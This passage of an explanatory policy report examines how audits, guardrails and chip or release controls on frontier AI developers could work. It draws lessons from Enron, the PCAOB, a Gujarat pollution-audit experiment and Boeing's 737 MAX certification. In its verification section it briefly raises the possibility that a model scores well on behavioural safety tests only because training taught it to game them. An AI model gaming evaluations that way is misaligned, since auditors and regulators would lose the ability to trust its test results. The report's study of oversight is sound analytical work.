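# Audits, guardrails and choke-point controls on AI: who would run them, with what powers, and what happens to inconvenient findings

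## What audits, guardrails and choke-point controls are

Audits, guardrails and choke-point controls are three kinds of measure for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In an audit, an outside party uses information that the public cannot see to check whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. A guardrail is a limit on what an AI model will do, or on what its developer may train or release. Engineers can build guardrails into software, companies can adopt them as their own rules, and legislatures can write them into law. A choke-point control governs access to an input or step that developers cannot easily do without, such as advanced chips or permission to release. Most proposals apply these measures to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level. Each law sets its own test for who counts as a frontier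 developer.

In early December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A guardrail was under discussion at the same time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on a measurement of training progress, and cross no limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, presents the company's own figures and describes the measure's drawbacks.

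The most familiar choke point is advanced chips, which US companies need a government licence to sell to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes how licensing reopened a path in January 2026 for selling one such chip, Nvidia's H200, to China, while members of Congress became more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips through cloud services.

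### How the three depend on one another

An auditor might find that a new model gives real help to a beginner who wants to make a biological weapon. The company can then fix the model, dispute the finding or sell the model anyway, unless something else constrains it. A guardrail attaches a consequence to the finding, such as a rule that no model with this ability may be sold without specified safeguards. But the company may break the rule, or rewrite it if the rule is its own. A choke-point control gives someone outside the company the power to withhold something it needs, as a government can when it issues release permits or chip licences.

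Choke-point controls and guardrails also depend on audits. An official who can block a release but has no trustworthy audit findings must either approve models unchecked or block them on suspicion. If nobody audits a guardrail, others have to take the developer's word that it stayed within the limit.

Two company proposals published eight days apart in 2026 differ on whether a failed test can stop a deployment. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail a test, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that power for models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but also warns against giving regulators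 too much power. The institute judges that most of what OpenAI's regime needs does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and the institutions to carry out assessments, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to a model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

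Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer's figure for the computing power used in a training run. A verifier might also repeat a sample of the weapons test to see whether the company ran it as described.

An audit draws on both to check more broadly whether the company does what its own policies, the law and good practice require. An auditor may have to read records of decisions, interview staff and trace where the computing power went. Usage has been looser than this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on what auditors need to see, calls audits "structured evaluations", and Brundage and colleagues themselves use "evaluation" for organisations as well as models.

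The distinction matters because a sound evaluation of one model can leave a company's risk badly misjudged. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Someone who tests the flagship may be right about it and miss a riskier system. A result can also become outdated when the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors and argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted a review of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first to reach the lowest of four "AI Assurance Levels", which rate how much confidence an audit can support.

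Verification needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that neither is available for the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk, researchers have no settled methods for measuring it, and a good score on a test of a model's behaviour may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra therefore thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". The objection is strong for loss of control but much weaker for simpler factual questions. An outsider with enough access can find out whether a company ran the test it says it ran, or whether it sells the same model that it tested.

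### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts text well. Engineers track progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text and falls as prediction improves. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Kaplan explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

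Staff can use a model inside the company before its release, including for research towards its successor. After release, customers usually access the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Each stage gives outsiders something to inspect and, in principle, something to control.

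| Stage | What an outsider could examine | What an outsider could control |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chip sales, data centres, plans for large training runs | Supply of chips and cloud computing |
| Training | Training logs, loss measurements, use of computing power | Permission to go past a set limit |
| Internal use | Tests for dangerous abilities, records of what AI agents do, security of the weights | Conditions on use inside the company |
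| Release | The finished model with its safeguards, and the evidence for its safety | Permission to release |
| After release | Incidents, changes to the model or its filters | Orders to repair, restrict or withdraw |

The stages in the middle of the table are the hardest to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens there, and proposes that developers disclose how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A release permit would come too late to prevent harm that begins during internal use, and would not cover a model that the company never releases. A limit on pretraining loss would not stop a developer from making a model more capable through reinforcement learning in the second stage, which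 does not affect that loss.

One kind of auditor is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its staff. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access.

### Six questions about any inspection

Almost every scheme promises independent inspectors, and the promise can mean very different things. Six questions bring the differences out.

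1. Who inspects? Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* finds proposals for private auditors, for a single independent or semi-independent testing body, for a government office that approves systems before release, and for teams inside companies. Others rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name in several US bills for private bodies, licensed or registered by government, that audit AI developers.
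2. Who chooses the inspectors and pays them? Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that they can easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate.
3. What may they see? With black-box access an evaluator can only put questions to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access the evaluator can inspect the weights and everything else inside. Most outside evaluators, Brundage and colleagues found, get no more than an ordinary user.
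4. What may they publish or decide? An inspector may turn private evidence into a public conclusion that readers have to take on trust. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult: it lets a company open its files without handing them to competitors.
5. Who must act on a finding? It may be the company, its board, a regulator or nobody. Tests against a defined standard lend themselves to firm consequences, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), such as compulsory repairs or a bar on entering the market.
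6. What happened to inconvenient findings? An inconvenient finding is a result that would cost the inspected party, or the body that ordered the inspection, money, time or standing if anyone published it or acted on it. The other answers may be there in a contract or a statute. This one takes a record of what people did.

An inspector's work depends heavily on its mandate, the written authority that sets out what it may examine, demand, publish and order. A mandate can be a law, a treaty or a private contract, and the same inspector may have different mandates for different reviews of the same company. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October 2026, was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could veto publication or strike out any passage, but it struck out nothing. METR's *Independent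 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on far more of the company's information. This time Anthropic used its redaction right, the inspected company's right to remove information from a public report, on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers had to take more on trust in the second review even though METR had seen more, which is likely when the evidence is also a trade secret.

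### What "feasible" means

A measure can be feasible in four senses: it is technically possible, someone has staffed and funded it, the law authorises it, and it still works when the result is unwelcome. People arguing about AI governance often settle one of these and treat the others as details.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules through computer hardware, and grades each on a four-point scale that starts with what a government could deploy today. Ansari graded them because they appear in policy proposals but engineers have largely not examined them. The grades may not last, because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

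The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the work lacks common technical standards. Setting a deadline for hiring an auditor does not increase the number of qualified organisations. The White House pledges of December 2026 also have no legal force, so a company that gives its auditor access this year may refuse it next year.

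The fourth sense is the most demanding. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, was legally required to have an audit, had a budget for it and used a large accounting firm, yet the fraud went on for years. The auditor had too much to lose by offending the client. The test for a choke point is different, because the restricted party will look for a way around it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent choke point, and predicts that any single point of control will fail in this way. Even if that is right, the controls may still be useful, because getting around them takes time and money. But since restricted parties may find a way around, a licence requirement on paper is poor evidence of control.

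### Why these cases

The evidence comes from ten cases. Three are from outside AI: auditors paid by the firms they inspect, both in company accounting and in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat; Boeing's certification of its own aircraft; and nuclear inspection. All three have long records that include failures. The other seven concern AI: New York City's audit law for hiring software, METR's work inside AI companies, an Illinois law on annual audits, Anthropic's safety policy, US checks before release, the European Commission's powers, and export controls on chips. The ten cases cover private and public inspectors, voluntary and compulsory rules, and very different powers to act on findings.

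The ten cases were chosen for variety rather than at random, so they cannot prove a general law about inspection. They probably lean towards failure, because a crash or a bankruptcy leads to an inquiry that publishes documents, while a success leaves few records. Only the Gujarat case includes a randomised experiment. Several of the AI cases are so new that nobody has yet had to act on an inconvenient finding. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that inspectors who report bad news always lose their jobs.

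## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check: company accounts and Gujarat's factories

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts each year and hire an outside accounting firm to check them. The auditors test the accounts that managers prepare by asking banks to confirm balances, tracing a sample of sales back to contracts and payments, and challenging estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will be paid. To do this they read ledgers, contracts and board minutes that investors never see. The public gets a short opinion, normally that the accounts are fair in all material respects. An auditor can withhold that opinion, which alarms lenders and shareholders, but cannot correct the accounts or fine anyone.

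Investors rely on the auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 1933, when Congress was drafting the first federal law on selling shares, US senators considered having government auditors do the work instead. At a hearing, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, representing New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter said. Congress left the job to private firms.

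### Enron and Wirecard

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron throughout the years of its fraud. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron's managers hid debts and bad investments in partnerships that looked independent, though Enron's chief financial officer ran some of them. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed how aggressive its accounting was, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised audit teams on hard accounting questions, objected to several of the partnership deals. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

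Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was starting to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies within three months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little of the firm remained.

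Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY, another of the big accounting firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at Asian banks, much of it at one bank in Singapore. For several years EY's auditors relied on documents from Wirecard and the trustee, and did not get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank. An EY employee had warned the firm in 2016 that Wirecard managers might have committed fraud. When EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients.

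Andersen overruled its own specialist, who had found the problem. Wirecard's auditors did not get the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fraud, a direct reply from a bank. Both audit firms kept signing the accounts, although they had the legal right to ask for the evidence they needed and to refuse to sign.

### What Congress changed, and what inspectors have found since

Congress responded to huge frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC that registers audit firms, sets audit standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine or bar them. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years, and moved the choice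 of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt this idea, so an audit firm can keep the same client for decades, and the audited company still pays it.

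The board inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors read the auditors' files on a selection of audits, chosen mostly for their risk. The finding that gets most attention, which appears in Part I.A of the public report, is that the auditors signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across all firms. For the six largest firms, Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

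| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement of the client's accounts. And because inspectors look for risky audits, the deficiency rates are a poor guide to the average audit. Still, more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors were finding that a fifth or more of the audits they reviewed at the four biggest firms lacked the evidence to support the auditor's opinion.

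Inspection works only if firms cannot prepare for it. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and used them to tidy up the files for those audits. Some of the lists came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

EY attributes the sharp fall in 2025 to $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked for 12 years as a lawyer at the board, doubts that better auditing explains all of it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' combined rate down from 20% to between 14% and 17%, but it fell to 8%. Kramer puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, though that does not rule out a change in which audits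 the inspectors picked. Two of the four reports are dated three and nine weeks after the others, which would fit a dispute over the findings. A firm has 30 days to contest its draft report before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings that remain.

Kramer concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process, and some evidence points the other way. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, and the board still publishes bad news. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the board's staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they inspected in 2025. But brokerage audits cannot settle whether the largest and most influential firms got special treatment, as Kramer suspects. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors improved or the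 inspections became more lenient. Directors on a client's audit committee can ask their auditor for the draft findings, and Kramer urges them to.

The suspicion arises from the board's difficult past two years. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the provision did not survive the Senate. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* set out a 9.4% budget cut, to $362.1 million, and a reduction in staff from 864 to 817. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also lowered the board's main source of funding, an annual fee on public companies and brokers, by 18.4%. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and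 $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate less on "a handful of audits in isolation" (quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*) and more on each firm's system of quality control. That could be an improvement, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports Logothetis as saying that the board might end up inspecting more individual audits. But the change would also give more weight to what firms say about themselves. In the same year, the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Congress ensured that audit firms could not refuse inspection or withhold the board's money, but it did not make the board independent of the SEC.

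### When it pays to shade a report

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's figures are wrong, and expects to lose the client by reporting it. Call the value of keeping the client R, the chance of being caught shading the report p, and the loss if caught L. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report when

R > p × L

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future profit, the chance of being caught is 5%, and being caught would cost $100 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. That is less than the client is worth, so shading is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of being caught rose above 10%, the loss from being caught rose above $200 million, or the client's value fell below $5 million.

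Sarbanes-Oxley reduced R by banning consulting, raised p through inspections, and raised L through the power to fine and bar firms. But the audit fee remained, and with it much of R. R can also include the money an auditor saves by skipping work, so an auditor may shade a report without having looked closely enough to know the truth.

The Andersen partners in Houston who handled Enron's account had different incentives from the firm as a whole. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm had its entire business to lose, so it should have been willing to give up the account. But the partners' careers depended on it. If the firm's L in the invented example rises to $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million, and it should refuse to shade the report. A partner who stands to gain $1 million in pay and promotion, and to lose $5 million in career earnings if caught,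 faces an expected loss of only $250,000. The partner therefore shades the report, while the firm bears most of the risk. Fining the firm deters shading only if the firm can control its partners.

The model leaves out honesty, which must have some effect, since auditors do sometimes report bad news against their own interests. It also treats getting caught as a single event, when in practice somebody has to discover the false report and somebody has to punish it. If the chance of either is close to zero, so is p.

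### The audit experiment in Gujarat

There is little evidence on what happens when auditors are assigned at random, because companies do not volunteer for it. The best evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1996, on the orders of its High Court, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

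The regulator thought the audit reports useless and barely read them. Duflo and colleagues found that plants under the existing system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010. The rest stayed under the existing system. The reform had four parts, each corresponding to a term in the model.

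| What changed for the reformed plants | Effect on the auditor |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random, and plants could not replace them | R falls: leniency no longer wins or keeps a client |
| A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year | R falls: the plant no longer controls the fee. L rises: the auditor has better-paid work to lose |
| Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced | p rises |
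| In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy | L rises: a false reading now costs money directly |

The parts support one another. Random assignment needs the re-checks because a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. With re-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, and auditors would still compete to be known as lenient. Higher pay alone would have raised auditors' incomes without giving them more reason to report accurately.

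Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, to compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The results were starkest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% with readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old system and about 5% under the reformed one, which is roughly 80% lower.

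Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so better auditors moving to the better-paid scheme does not explain the gap. The researchers could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts by experiment. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

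About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. The average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The improvement came entirely from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

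The regulator's use of penalties explains that pattern. Its heaviest penalties were threatening to close a plant and ordering its electricity cut off. These made up less than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit. An accurate report therefore put a plant at serious risk only if it was among the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cleaned up.

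### More inspections, few more penalties

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at a random set of plants and found only a slight rise in compliance. Their working paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that half of the 960 plants received the extra visits. Inspectors wrote more than twice as many citations for breaking the limits, but the regulator imposed no more of the costly penalties than before. The share of plants in compliance rose by about 4 percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

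The extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, whereas the regulator normally goes where it expects trouble. When it chose for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it thought dirtiest as often as ten times a year. The extra visits therefore found many modest violations, which the regulator had never tended to punish severely, but no additional extreme ones. A plant manager who is cited and then hears nothing more learns that breaking the limit costs little. The researchers estimate that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much in penalties and clean-up as the average inspection elsewhere.

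Duflo and colleagues read this as a case for targeting. They estimate that the inspections the regulator chose for itself produced three times as much clean-up as the same number of random ones would have. But targeting worked because the regulator aimed its inspections at the plants it was prepared to shut. Random visits would have achieved more if it had also been willing to penalise moderate violations.

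### How much of this carries over to AI

The first difficulty is that the market for AI audits is small. In Gujarat, an audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, and the scheme had dozens of audit firms. Only a few companies train frontier models, and only a few organisations can audit them. An auditor with four clients of equal size gets a quarter of its income from each, which makes it far more dependent on each client than Andersen was on Enron. R is therefore large, and it may not be money. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it needs their permission for access, and a company that disliked one report could offer less access for the next. Compulsory audits, such as the annual ones Illinois requires, do not lower R if the developer may still choose and replace its auditor.

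Random assignment among three or four auditors would still stop a company from picking the mildest, although the auditors would know they would soon meet every developer again. Changing the pairing each year would also waste effort, because an auditor needs months to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's books. A fixed term of several years that the developer cannot cut short would remove most of the threat of dismissal and preserve the auditor's expertise. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

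Paying auditors from a central pool would break the link between what they report and what they earn, and frontier developers could easily afford a compulsory levy to fund it. But someone has to set the levy and assign the audits, and the PCAOB's experience shows that whoever controls the fee can cut it. The danger is greater for AI than for accounting, because governments buy AI models, want their own countries' companies to win, and may be as reluctant as the developer to hear that a model is unsafe.

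Whether re-checking works depends on what the auditor measured. In Gujarat a second team could go to the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later. Some AI tests are nearly as repeatable. If the developer preserves the model and the auditor records the questions and settings, another team can run the test again and should get similar results. But given the lack of settled methods that Cotra describes, re-checkers would have no true reading to compare with a conclusion about the risk of losing control of AI. Paying auditors for accuracy would go wrong here, because they would earn most by guessing what the re-checkers were going to say.

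For conclusions of that kind, the PCAOB offers a better model than the engineering colleges. Its inspectors check whether the evidence in the audit file was enough to support the opinion, rather than redoing the audit. They can do this even when nobody knows the right answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. But AI assessment still lacks common standards, so an inspector and an auditor who disagree about how much evidence is enough have no agreed way to settle it.

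The small number of auditors also weakens L. After Andersen's collapse only four giant firms remained, and governments became wary of losing another. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, amid concern that a conviction might leave only three. If a law requires audits and only three organisations can perform them, a threat to strike one off is hard to believe. Penalties on individuals, or a ban on new clients like the one EY received in Germany, would be easier to carry out. One advantage of a small market is that everyone knows who signed what. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives where the market is concentrated, but add that recent US history shows reputation is not enough without a regulator.

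Honest auditing was only part of the reason emissions fell in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants cut theirs because the pollution board could disconnect their electricity and had done so before. About one plant in ten in the study had lost its utilities in the year before the experiment. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors face no such penalty for bad findings. Customers or insurers might react if they see the report and understand it. Otherwise a developer could get a bad report from an honest auditor and carry on much as before, as Gujarati plants slightly over the limit did after they were cited.

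## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification to company staff

A factory in Gujarat hired an outside firm to inspect it, but in US aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the inspection of a new airliner. They act for the government while the company pays their salaries. Before a manufacturer can sell an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of both jobs to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do the same.

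The fullest account of how this delegation went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and the FAA's files, and its main findings agree with those of the US transportation department's inspector general and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators.

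### How the FAA delegates

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Organization Designation Authorization, a programme the FAA created in 2005 and had fully introduced by 2009, gave the authority to the company instead. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 delegates of its own, known as authorised representatives, with little FAA involvement. It put managers and advisers between the delegates and the agency so that the FAA's experts would not be overwhelmed with enquiries. Delegates could contact FAA engineers directly only about technical points, such as how to apply an agreed method of showing compliance.

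A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check was gone. The FAA could still remove a delegate but seldom did, and one earlier removal took more than three years.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the design. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 delegates, and some of the engineers were new to the work. In February 2017, three FAA staff unions warned that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that spot checks after certification would probably miss unsafe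 features.

### One test result and two crashes

The MAX was an update of a 1967 design. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher, so the nose tended to pitch up too far in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

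Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to discount each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Evidence that MCAS was new or hard to handle was therefore inconvenient for Boeing.

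Boeing had such evidence by November 2012. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates knew about it. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required them to.

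In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The staff decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. They checked the plan with a delegate, who agreed to it.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. The redesign let the software act at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. Later on the morning of the approval, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let Boeing take MCAS out of the flight manual. The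 group agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of it either. Prosecutors later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud that FAA group, and the company settled in January 2021 for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight. A delegate raised concerns about this and faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot kept countering MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser far out of position. Boeing made minor adjustments, decided the software violated no requirement, and did not pass the delegate's concerns to the FAA.

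The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign and had flown with the new version, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that handled training. The safety assessment was also split between two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the automatic flight controls. The FAA at first kept the approval of both assessments. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser assessment and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the flight-control assessment because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft that March. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a fuller review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

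Boeing says in its defence that it told regulators about MCAS by name for years, informed them that its range had grown, and let FAA staff observe it in test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence from regulators, but objects to how the company described it. After the first crash, a draft review by FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. If the staff were right, Boeing could have withheld the simulator result from the FAA without breaking the rules.

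In the first crash, on 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing's bulletin to pilots and the FAA's emergency directive explained how to respond but did not mention MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

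### Pressure on delegates and on the agency

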